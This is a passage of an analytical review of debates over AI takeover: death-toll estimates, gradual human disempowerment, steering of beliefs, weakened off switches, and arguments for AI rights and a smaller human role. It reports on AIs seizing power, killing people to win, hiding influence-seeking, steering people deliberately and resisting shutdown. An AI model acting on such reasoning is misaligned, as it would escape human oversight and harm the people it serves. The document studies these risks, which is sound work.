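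Greenblatt's notes suggest that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. That looks too low, because a trillionth corresponds to less than two days of delay, and the AI would have to find and scan 8 billion people without holding up its expansion any longer than that. In the discussion, Greenblatt calls the delays for scanning and for sheltering people comparable. If so, an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive would gain little by digitising them against their will.

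These estimates cover only humans. A commenter points out that an AI that cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about humans would need far more resources, because it would have to preserve whole ecosystems. Greenblatt accepts this but finds it more natural for an AI to care especially about human preferences.

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing everyone, and he compares this with what people spend on things they barely care about. For humanity as a whole, a trillionth is about $100 a year, a month's delay is equivalent to about $1,700 a year, and a billionth is $100,000 a year. Most societies would pay much more than $100 a year to preserve the environment, to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about, to help aliens, to treat fictional characters well, or to respect familiar gods that they are fairly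 sure don't exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer with their forty-one stones that an AI wouldn't spare people just because doing so was easy. Christiano's argument still holds, because it relies on the AI having some preference about people. He claims the AI would gain so little from their atoms that even a tiny preference would outweigh it. That includes preferences people could not survive, such as a wish to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. He sees no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care about people at all, one way or the other. He could accept odds as low as 50 percent that it would care a little, but not 10 percent.

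### When a small preference buys nothing

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1 percent of the budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a living Earth to a dead one, all else equal, but care more about the billions of stars it would lose by waiting. The commenter thinks Greenblatt has the default backwards, and that small motives would usually have no effect unless the AI had some extra feature, such as a taste for variety.

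Another commenter assumes that one person needs 8 tonnes of matter to live in minimal comfort. By this estimate, an AI could use the same matter, at a plausible density of computation, to compute in one second what would take all of today's computers about 3 billion years.

Greenblatt replies that by a small motive he means a willingness to give up between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, however large those are. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would spare nobody, since it wouldn't matter to the AI that people were using the matter first. But people often have other kinds of motives, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. One critic finds it very implausible that a superintelligence would share this human insensitivity to scale, because such insensitivity would badly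 damage its other abilities.

Greenblatt's reply is coherent, but it means his estimate requires more than it first appears to. An AI could care a little about people in the everyday sense and still lack the kind of motive his estimate depends on.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In September 2025 Greenblatt gave numerical estimates of what would happen if an AI takeover occurred. Besides ordinary death, he counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without their informed consent so that they adore it or want wildly different things, or if it digitises them when they would object on reflection. People who agree to become digital copies count as survivors. He defines extinction as the death, in this sense, of every human in the universe within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He disregards humans whom the AI creates later with no real link to people alive today, and he doesn't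 count it as extinction if humanity makes an informed choice to end. He expects most of the deaths to come within a few years, though the last survivors might hold out much longer.

He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because someone else makes it worth the AI's while. He then gives a 20 percent chance that such a motive is not enough:

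0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

That is his "around 70 percent" for a small motive that exists and does its job. He also sees a 30 percent chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would probably overcome whatever defeats a small one. Allowing for this, he lowers the failure rate from 20 percent to about 15, and the result rises slightly:

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

In the other 28 percent of cases, expansion would kill most people if it went ahead. Some AIs may not want to expand fast, so Greenblatt puts the chance that a high fraction of people die this way at 25 percent, including a 15 percent chance that everyone does. By his estimates, expansion kills about 30 percent of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of that average, other cases with a high death toll for 7, and cases with a lower toll for roughly another 7.

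An AI might also actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so a system could come out of it with strange goals that concern them directly. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to matter much, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less tied to the particular people now alive. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat it had made, or because another system offered it something in return, and the results could be worse than death.

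Finally, the AI might kill people in order to win. Greenblatt is least certain here, and thinks the toll could be most of humanity or almost nobody. His figures for all three causes are:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider death toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die |
| Active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
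| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people on average |

If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

which Greenblatt gives as roughly 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases he supposes that about 35 percent of people die, so expected deaths are

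0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

He doesn't derive the 35 percent, but his other numbers come close to it. In cases where humanity survives, he puts deaths from expansion at about 16 percent of people and deaths from the takeover at about 21 percent, with active motives adding a little.

The result depends mostly on the 85 percent chance assigned to an AI caring even a little. One reader of the notes accepts the general reasoning but puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If it is 15 percent and everything else stays the same, the chance of a motive that works falls to about 13 percent. Expansion would then kill most people in well over 80 percent of takeovers, which is not far from what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

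Greenblatt later became slightly less optimistic. In the discussion, he put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on people at about 35 percent. He put the chance that trade would give it an incentive to do so at 75 percent, provided that the AI responded to such trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 0.84, almost exactly his original figure. But he agrees that they are correlated, which lowers the total, and the conditions on trade lower it further. He now puts the chance that expansion would kill more than half of all people at about 35 percent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent.

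He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he doesn't think people should act very differently depending on whether 25 or 90 percent of people would die. Christiano similarly finds losing control with a 50 percent chance of death about 70 percent as alarming as losing control with a 90 percent chance. A participant in his 2023 exchange with Soares worried that listeners would picture the other half of cases as small utopias. Christiano's estimate doesn't support that picture, because it covers only whether people die, and an AI that kept them alive could still want other things for them that they would hate.

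### How people could still die

Christiano thinks complete indifference is a less likely reason for mass death than several others. In 2023 he thought the most likely was war between AIs. AI civilisation as a whole would gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but an AI that expands a few days before its rival may take a much larger share of everything. Sparing people could then make that AI lose most of what it hoped to gain, and a willingness to give up a billionth of it would not be enough to save them. Greenblatt makes the same exception for AIs that are racing each other and can't coordinate.

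Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. A takeover that sudden would leave people helpless, but Christiano observes that if progress were as abrupt as MIRI expects, sparing them would delay the AI by hours or days instead of a month.

An AI too weak to guard people may kill them to win, and Christiano notes that it may also have to carry out threats. Greenblatt adds that an AI could kill most people to keep power it had only partly secured, and that failed takeover attempts by earlier AIs could also cause mass deaths. Having more rogue AIs makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic.

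Greenblatt nevertheless keeps his estimate for this cause fairly low, partly because human coups kill a much smaller share of the population than one might expect. Commenters reply that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI would not. Greenblatt answers that some governments get their income from minerals and need few citizens, and that mass killing provokes a stronger response from the survivors. He points out that in *AI 2027*, killing people at the end made almost no difference to the AI's chances of success, and killing them earlier would only have put its position at risk. He also asks how much an AI would improve its odds by killing 90 percent of people instead of 30 percent. When another commenter suggests that an AI could take over by starting a nuclear war, he guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

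One critic sees a tension in this position. An AI can most easily leave people alone if it gets far ahead of them very fast, but Greenblatt and others who hold the position think such sudden leaps are less likely than gradual progress. Gradual progress means more AIs that are only somewhat stronger than humanity and have something to fear from it. Greenblatt answers that such AIs could also build up power slowly, without killing anyone. That is one possible strategy, but it is much less clear that every AI strong enough to attempt a takeover would be patient enough to follow it.

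The AI's patience also matters after it has taken over. Greenblatt accepts that a small motive to spare people could fail if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it values. An AI that discounted the future by just 0.0012 percent a year would lose a millionth from that delay. At 3 percent a year, which is not an unusual rate in human economic planning, it would lose about one part in 400, and even some of the motives that Greenblatt calls large would be too small. He replies that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, since much of what they want would lose its value before they finished, and that they would be more willing to accept deals from people.

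An AI might also never get round to keeping people alive. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are rarely good at pursuing extremely small aims that need few resources and differ from whatever else they are doing. This is a problem for Christiano's $100 comparison, which is about what people would be willing to pay rather than what they would actually get done. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better placed to act on tiny priorities, and he considers this kind of failure plausible but unlikely.

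### Disempowerment as the baseline

Nesov goes further than Christiano or Greenblatt and expects survival without control to be the normal result. In the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he puts the chance of extinction at about 20 percent and the chance that humanity gets a significant part of the cosmic endowment at about 2 percent. He gives perhaps another 1 percent to futures in which AIs warp human lives against people's considered wishes. That leaves a more than 75 percent chance of permanent disempowerment with a good quality of life.

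These odds are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's. Nesov is forecasting where AI development is heading, whether or not an AI seizes power, and he is more interested in whether humanity survives than in whether the people now alive do. If an AI let everyone die and later restarted humanity from genetic data, Nesov would count that as survival, while Greenblatt would probably call it extinction.

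Nesov's argument depends on AIs having what he calls minimal alignment. He compares it to how people would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people would probably not let it die out if saving it took almost no resources and carried no risk. Training on human writing, along with partly successful attempts to give AIs good values, might produce a similar attitude towards humanity. This attitude would last only if the AIs could also keep their own values, and those of their successors, from drifting.

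Nesov describes one way those early values could carry over into superintelligence. The first AIs able to do research without people might be saner than people and realise that nobody, including them, yet knows how to align something much smarter. They might then halt the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until they could pass on their own values safely. A commenter thinks this unlikely and expects any real AI to favour going faster. Even so, Nesov thinks most of the danger of catastrophe or extinction comes before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, when they could still lose a conflict with people.

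The same commenter calls Nesov's baseline "a very fragile equilibrium". If AIs valued people a little less than other uses for the same resources, people would die out, quickly or slowly. With a little more concern for people, the AIs would start to take human opinions into account and would in effect be sharing power. People would live comfortably without control only if the AIs' concern for them fell between those levels, even though nobody designed it to.

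The band is wider than this suggests. If sparing people delays the AI by a month, the lower edge is near one part in 60 billion. The upper edge is vague, but Greenblatt's threshold for a large motive, a thousandth, seems a cautious choice, and it is 60 million times the lower edge. With a thousandth, humanity would have about 4 million of the 4 billion galaxies and could still have no say over the rest. How likely an AI's concern is to fall in the band depends on how training distributes such motives. If every share from nothing to everything were equally likely, almost all AIs would land above the band and share power. If each tenfold range of shares were equally likely, a good many would land inside it, but nobody has evidence for either distribution.

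How an AI cares about people may be a bigger problem for this argument than how much it cares. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having some humanlike values is different from holding all human values at a low weight, and that people would get nothing unless the AI cared about them in exactly the right way. The commenter with the peaches adds that an AI that acted on tiny preferences could have many besides keeping people alive. It might want to make Earth beautiful, save its ecosystem, or fill it with intelligent life, and it could kill everyone in the process.

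Greenblatt replies that an AI could destroy Earth for such a purpose and still keep people alive elsewhere using few resources. His reply works if the AI also wants them alive, which is in dispute. Nesov accepts that his argument fails unless the AI is at least minimally aligned, and that the fact that sparing people takes few resources helps only up to a point.

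## The case that people lose control gradually or without noticing

Most of the estimates above are about what AIs would do with people once they hold power. People might give AIs that power through many small decisions that each look sensible, without an attack or a moment of defeat.

### Getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives an early version of this story. Developers train a machine learning system by trial and error against a score, so it becomes good at whatever they can score. It is easier to measure whether a system persuaded someone than whether it helped them find out what is true, easier to count reported crimes than prevented ones, and easier to measure wealth on paper than real control over resources. In Christiano's account, as AI does more of the world's work, society gets better at producing what it can measure, while everything else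 falls behind.

At first people notice the problem and try to fix it with new rules and better measures. But they also need some measure to judge each fix, and as the economy becomes more complicated, they rely on AI to design the fixes and judge them. Reported crime keeps falling and portfolio values keep rising, while fewer and fewer people can tell whether the figures still reflect reality. Christiano doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

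*What failure looks like* calls this gradual loss of control going out with a whimper, but it also describes a sudden loss. Training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as that helps them gain it. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off many failures at once, and people would discover that they could no longer run things without the machines. People who cite the essay for its account of gradual loss sometimes forget that the gradual loss makes the sudden one possible.

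Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people couldn't simply reverse course, because they would have no other way of getting the work done and the system they had built could stop them. By then, almost everyone doing anything in the world, AIs included, would oppose going back. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says that in the riskiest worlds he thinks likely, very few humans understand the domains that matter most.

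### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account, and it doesn't assume that any AI seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems can't run without people. A factory needs workers who are fed, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up, and an army needs soldiers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this second protection because no society has ever gone without it.

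If AI did the work, institutions would no longer depend on human labor. People would also be less able to steer them deliberately, because a strike has no effect when nobody needs the strikers' work. In this scenario, the institutions become misaligned, even if the AIs inside them do exactly what their operators ask.

The machine-learning conference ICML published a version as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its case rests on incentives and historical comparisons rather than new data. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses nearly all of it, but thinks it is generous to say that institutions serve people "fairly well". He thinks they often serve people terribly, and that people get by because modern societies produce a surplus large enough to cover what bad institutions waste.

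**The economy.** Most people earn their money from work, and their spending influences what companies make. Once AI can do a job more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff lose business to those that don't. Comparative advantage might still leave people with something worth selling, but David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Wiblin that humans could be too slow and unreliable to be worth including in a fast, automated production line. He also expects investors to stop funding universities and other training once automation gives better returns, which would leave people further behind.

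People could lose influence over the economy while getting richer. Suppose households account for 60 percent of all spending today. If their spending doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 1.2 percent. Companies would then have far more reason to supply chips and power to each other than to supply people.

**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that leaves its followers starving or unable to work tends to disappear along with them, so lasting cultures have had to be compatible with people staying alive and fairly productive. This limit weakens when AIs write much of what people read, exchange ideas with each other and run the economy. A belief that was very bad for people could then spread without weakening the society that held it. Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly critical, calls this a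 great point.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better economies and armies, rather than because rulers became more enlightened. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government staffed by humans can only do what its staff are willing to carry out. Police officers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks may quietly ignore a cruel rule.

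Duvenaud thinks mass unemployment would also turn governments against civil liberties. A state can tolerate protesters who block roads when most people have jobs to go to. It might collapse if 30 or 40 percent of the population could protest every day with AI to help them organise, so it would restrict protest. It would also no longer have to let people move freely to get to work. If everybody lived on a basic income from a fixed budget, each group would have a reason to fear the influence of every other group. He concedes that this last argument is weaker if people can join together and win a bigger budget.

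The three changes make each other harder to resist. Voters who want to protect jobs might turn to the law, but the companies replacing workers have growing profits to spend on lobbying and advertising. Voters also get more and more of their news from AI, and their government is competing with others that have fewer scruples. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulates a loop of this kind, in which human institutions lose the capacity to recover after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These figures follow from equations that Sahoo chose and did not fit to any real government. They illustrate the claim that safeguards delay this outcome without preventing it, but they aren't evidence for it.

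### A government that lives off AI

Take a country where workers earn 60 percent of national income and the government depends heavily on taxing them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, borrow a formula from two economists, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for the most that a government can raise from labour as a share of the economy:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

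Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* is how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If *ε* is set to 1 for illustration, the maximum is 37.5 percent of the economy when workers earn 60 percent of income, 9 percent when they earn a tenth, and 1 percent when they earn a hundredth.

The government makes up the difference by taxing AI companies, so it has good reason to supply them with land and electricity and to stop them from moving abroad. Citizens still vote, but a minister who slows the companies down to please voters also cuts the revenue that pays for their benefits. Schools no longer produce future taxpayers, so to the government they are only an expense. A government whose police and army also run on AI could survive even if nearly everyone hated it.

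Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or another resource rather than their citizens' work. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because the state has no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have used oil money to pay for hospitals, schools and many public jobs, and their citizens live comfortably by world standards while having little say in who rules them. Venezuela does have widespread poverty, but it was also an electoral democracy for about four decades while it depended on oil. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

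The comparison with oil states supports the prediction that people would lose influence more than the prediction that they would become destitute. A Gulf monarchy is fairly close to a world in which people have comfort without control. Norway is an encouraging case, but it tests only part of the theory, since it still taxes wages and needs its people to work. Gulf states need people too, because foreign workers do much of the labour and rulers depend on human soldiers, so a state run by AI could go further than any oil state has. The people who run oil states also have relatives, a religion and a language in common with those they rule, and an automated administration would have none of these ties.

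Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter so much. He recalls Mitt Romney's remark about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no income tax, and who could still vote. He thinks people have been able to protect themselves because they could stop working or, as a last resort, rebel. If he is right, a country should worry less about where its revenue comes from than about whether humans or AIs staff its police and army.

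### Steering what people want

In the account so far, people know what they want but lose the means of getting it. AI could also change what they want and believe, possibly without reducing their formal powers.

People can lose control without anyone planning it. Suppose a company tests many versions of an AI assistant and keeps whichever one people use most. If flattery and comforting half-truths keep people talking, the company will keep a flattering version, even though nobody there decided to mislead anyone. Hundreds of millions of people may then ask the same assistant whom to trust or how to vote, and its errors will be biased in the same direction for all of them. Researchers can measure some of these effects in real use. Sahoo also worries about governments, because systems that select for attention push officials towards visible emergencies and away from slow problems, such as the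 decline of their own ability to make decisions.

Davidson sees a natural limit to this exploitation. People whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose better products will flourish and others will copy them. He admits that this argument is not conclusive. It works best for harm that other people can see, such as addiction. If someone is healthy and content but wrong about who runs the country, others will see no harm to avoid.

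A misaligned system could deliberately steer people, perhaps without lying. Most decisions involve a trade-off, and an adviser who describes one side more vividly can often get the answer it prefers while the person still feels they made the choice. An assistant could obey every instruction and still influence which instructions it received. Politicians would be obvious targets. Duvenaud expects them to become "passthroughs" for AI systems, and he thinks voters may feel better represented at first because AI advice will often be good.

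People would be more likely to discover accidental steering than deliberate steering. An assistant that flatters because users preferred flattery in a product test has no reason to hide it, so researchers could compare its users with other people and look for a shift in their opinions. A system that steered people on purpose would have good reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

### When every AI obeys

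According to Mowshowitz, people could gradually lose control even if no AI is misaligned, disobeys anyone, revolts or conspires. A toy model from one of the theory's defenders shows how this might happen. Two groups compete, and each has AIs that do exactly as they are told. The people in group A ask their AIs to make the group as powerful as possible. Those in group B ask for the same thing, on condition that humans stay in charge. The condition puts group B at a disadvantage, so group A wins, and its humans are no longer in charge.

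Critics reply that B may lose resources only once. Suppose the two groups start out equal and keeping humans in charge takes a fifth of B's resources at the beginning, after which both grow at the same speed. B then holds 44 percent of the total permanently, which is hardly disempowerment. Suppose instead that, from the same equal start, human oversight slows B every year, so that B grows by 95 percent a year while A doubles. B still has about 44 percent after ten years, but only 7 percent after a century. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether supervising AI causes a one-time loss or permanently slower growth, and nobody knows which. Oversight that relies on people reading and understanding looks likely to slow growth permanently, while oversight by trusted AIs might not.

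A working off switch wouldn't guarantee that people keep control. Suppose engineers have solved the shutdown problem, so that even very powerful AIs stop when told to and never try to prevent it. People might still not use the switch if hospitals, banks and food supplies depended on the AIs and no human staff could take over. A company that stopped its AIs for a month to correct them would lose its customers to a company that didn't. The companies could agree to stop together, but each would do best if the others stopped first.

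People might also give up the switch. Some would see shutting down an AI as killing it, or would believe that AIs deserve to inherit the world. A director might fear that hackers or the other directors would use the switch at the wrong moment. A parliament could give AIs a legal right not to be shut down, and companies would then build the next models without a switch. Even if a later parliament repealed the law, there might be no switch left to use.

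Until something like that happens, the loss is not permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, because people could still take back control if they managed to coordinate. That condition could last a long time, with people holding a working veto they never use.

### Whether loyal AIs would warn their owners

Several critics doubt that people with loyal and very capable AIs would lose control gradually or without noticing. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* agrees with Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, and thinks that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not an existential threat by itself. The commenter argues that shareholders, presidents and chief executives want to keep their power, so they would ask their AIs whether a new arrangement put it at risk, and a loyal AI would tell them the truth.

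One critic on LessWrong argued that a gradual or unnoticed loss of control seems unlikely to end with everyone disempowered if three conditions hold. AI makers must be able to prevent blatant lying and tampering with measurements, nobody must give AIs strong property rights before people have good reason to trust them, and no great power must come to see a world war as a good idea. Under these conditions, owners and politicians can see what their AIs are doing and change it.

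One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that the story still holds under all three conditions. Companies already do much of their harm without outright lies, by pursuing their incentives ruthlessly. Laws may deny rights to AIs, but competition will lead people to let AIs make decisions in practice, and the co-author expected this condition to fail first. The story doesn't require war, although fear of war would add to the pressure. On whether owners would see what is going on, the co-author admitted having very little sense of what the shares they owned themselves were doing.

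The critic was not persuaded. He argued that shareholders may not follow what their companies do, but they still receive the profits and can spend them as they like. He asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, that ended with AIs rather than a few very rich people in charge of the future.

Davidson comes closest to describing how people could gradually lose control, although he is a sceptic. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, spread over several rival blocs, selling AIs that don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. Users get used to their AIs spending some resources on the AIs' own projects, and adopt beliefs that justify it. Many prefer AIs that play down the danger, and treat warnings from more truthful ones as attacks on their status. Sensible people keep their investments, but they start fewer companies and become a shrinking minority.

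Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also doubts that slight misalignment would last for years, because nearly aligned AIs would help people finish aligning them, and AIs that sabotaged that work would be attempting an ordinary takeover. Because people would lose control slowly, they would also have time to understand what was happening and respond.

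Time helps only if people can act together, and they often fail to, even against dangers they understand well. It also matters whose AI gives the warning. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable models and give citizens weaker ones that can't organise an effective protest. On the whole, the objection explains well why somebody would keep power, but it gives much less reassurance about the billions of people who own little and don't govern.

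### Whether owners would keep their power

Davidson accepts that wages will disappear but thinks Kulveit and colleagues draw the wrong conclusion. If AIs earn nothing, then all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, companies can make more AIs so quickly that pay falls to about what it takes to run them. If it doesn't fall, governments can tax it at more than half and give the money to people. Nor does competition force anyone to let AIs own property, since a person can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds. He sees nothing wrong with handing over decisions in this way if the AIs are well aligned, and thinks that refusing to could be a grave mistake. (The researcher Matthew Barnett goes further and defends a smaller human share on moral grounds.)

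The economist Tyler Cowen also expects ownership to protect people. He points out that any one person is already helpless against a society that unites against them, yet societies rarely unite to rob individuals, and he sees no reason why AIs in China and America would collude against humans. Mowshowitz replies that the argument never involved collusion. He thinks AIs that compete with each other are no safer, because then nobody can protect humans. He also expects many owners to let their AIs act on their own, since an AI that has to wait for human approval will lose to one that doesn't.

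The English aristocrats in Duvenaud's example owned a lot of land, but as far as he knows they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became far richer. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital would not prevent disempowerment, because owners have to keep moving their money into whatever grows fastest, and those who don't understand the economy are badly placed to do that. Davidson would answer that a loyal AI can do the investing, and he seems right that this removes most of the problem if the AI really is loyal.

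Owning assets doesn't remove the problem of enforcement. Shares have value because courts and police enforce shareholders' claims. Duvenaud asks why owners' claims would still be honored in a machine economy a thousand times larger than today's, when the owners neither produce anything nor understand what is happening. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep collecting a small rent indefinitely. Neither side claims certainty, and both expect ownership to protect, at best, the people who already own something.

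### Resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both treat technology as the force that drives history and society as the thing it acts on, and that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. In both, society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to new technology before.

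People's response to AI will depend on what they believe about it, which Jedlička compares to a bank run. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its accounts were in order. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off mass movements, bans or conflict between states before such AI exists. He calls this kind of break a social singularity and thinks it could lead to several different futures.

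Jedlička is surely right that a steady, unopposed decline is unlikely. But opposition could still fail, and he doesn't claim otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and in answer they point to interlocking pressures on the economy, culture and state. Duvenaud's version is full of conflict, and in it protests lead governments to take away people's freedoms. Whether resistance helps or backfires probably depends on timing. A general strike is a serious threat while the economy needs workers, but twenty years later it might only give a government a reason to automate the last few jobs.

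### Survival or slow extinction

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would remain comfortable after gradual disempowerment, and they conclude that the process could plausibly end in extinction. People need a good deal of land, energy and clean air, and a population with no influence could eventually be unable to secure even those. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss Andrew Critch's long-standing argument that an economy of machines could use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water and breathable air, without any machine intending to kill anyone.

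Mowshowitz thinks people are unlikely to survive for long once they have lost control. He separates the moment when humanity has no way out from the moment when people die. He quotes a forecast by the researcher known as Davidad that the first is one to five years away and the second is ten to twenty, mainly because robotics is hard. In the years between, people would be living without control, and many of them might be enjoying it.

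Duvenaud describes how such a period could end. For a while, goods and services become very cheap, and people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. Then a resource runs short, perhaps land or power. A family's acre could instead support millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving to whoever makes the decisions, and keeping "legacy humans" alive starts to look "criminally decadent".

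If the economy grew a thousandfold, a thousandth of its output could give everyone today's standard of living, provided that land and energy became no scarcer relative to everything else. Christiano and Greenblatt would expect an AI with even a slight concern for people to give up that much. But their argument assumes that somebody is in a position to decide, and they make an exception for AIs that are racing each other, which covers most of the gradual scenario. A company that wanted to spare people might be unable to give up a thousandth of its output if its competitors gave up nothing. For survivors of a gradual loss of control, it may matter less whether any AI cares about them than whether competition eases.

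## The case that a smaller human role can be acceptable

Kulveit and colleagues think a steady loss of human influence would be a disaster even if nobody fought over it. Matthew Barnett thinks it could turn out well. He expects AIs to become far richer and more powerful than people and to want different things, but doesn't think this has to leave individual people worse off.

### Barnett's argument

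Barnett's main example is the aristocracy, which lost much of its standing through the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse afterwards, and most other people came to live much better.

Barnett argues that even if human labour lost its value, people could live off land, businesses and investments, as retirees do. The law would protect their property even though AIs would be strong enough to take it. Like Cowen, he points out that everyone already depends on this kind of protection.

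AIs would keep such laws out of self-interest, because they would own most of the wealth and have the most to lose if property became insecure. If a government seized the savings of everyone over 80, younger people would wonder whether they were next. An AI that expects newer models to overtake it would also have a reason to support rules that protect older generations. People would be easy to defeat, but an AI would gain little by attacking them because they would pose no threat. Barnett compares such an attack to Jeff Bezos stealing from a minimum-wage worker.

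All of this assumes that no AI or alliance of AIs can easily overpower everyone else. Barnett doubts that AIs would unite against humans. He does worry that war between AIs could kill many people, but he would blame such a war more on failed peacekeeping institutions than on misalignment.

He also argues that AIs may be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, and that it is arbitrary to favour minds made of cells over equally sophisticated minds made of silicon. He thinks people should let peaceful, law-abiding AIs pursue their own goals, as parents let their children grow up and pursue theirs.

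Barnett objects when writers call a world a catastrophe without saying that everyone in it might be much better off than today. He imagines AIs owning 99.99 percent of the universe and people owning the rest. If 4 billion galaxies are reachable, the figure Nesov uses, people would own 400,000 galaxies, or about 5 million stars for each person now alive.

### What the aristocrats kept

The aristocrats had advantages that people might not have in an economy of AIs. The society that replaced theirs was still human, so their descendants could go into business, marry into the new rich, vote and stand for parliament. Its factories sold to people, so they made clothes and medicines that aristocrats could use too. AIs that traded mainly with each other would not have that reason to make things people could use.

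The comparison also relies on a gentle case. Britain's aristocrats lost power slowly under a legal system they had helped to build, while Russia's lost their land within months in 1917 and many fled or died. This contrast supports Barnett's emphasis on law and peaceful change, but it also means the British example shows only what can happen when the rising group chooses to keep the old rules.

### A model of war and trade

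In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue that legal rights for AIs could keep peace between humans and AIs. Their argument is about human safety and does not depend on whether AIs have feelings.

They begin with current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing other aims will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts will take the company's side. The AI would then achieve none of its aims, so it has a reason to strike first. In the model each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

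| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and humans face the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000.

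Salib and Goldstein first consider a law that protects AIs from deletion but still lets humans put them to work. If humans exploit an obedient AI, the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting back would bring it only 1,000, and humans keep exploiting it because leaving it alone would bring them only 3,000. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no way of splitting that value keeps the peace, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it. Whatever the AI gains under such a law is also taken from humans, so the AI would expect humans to take it back.

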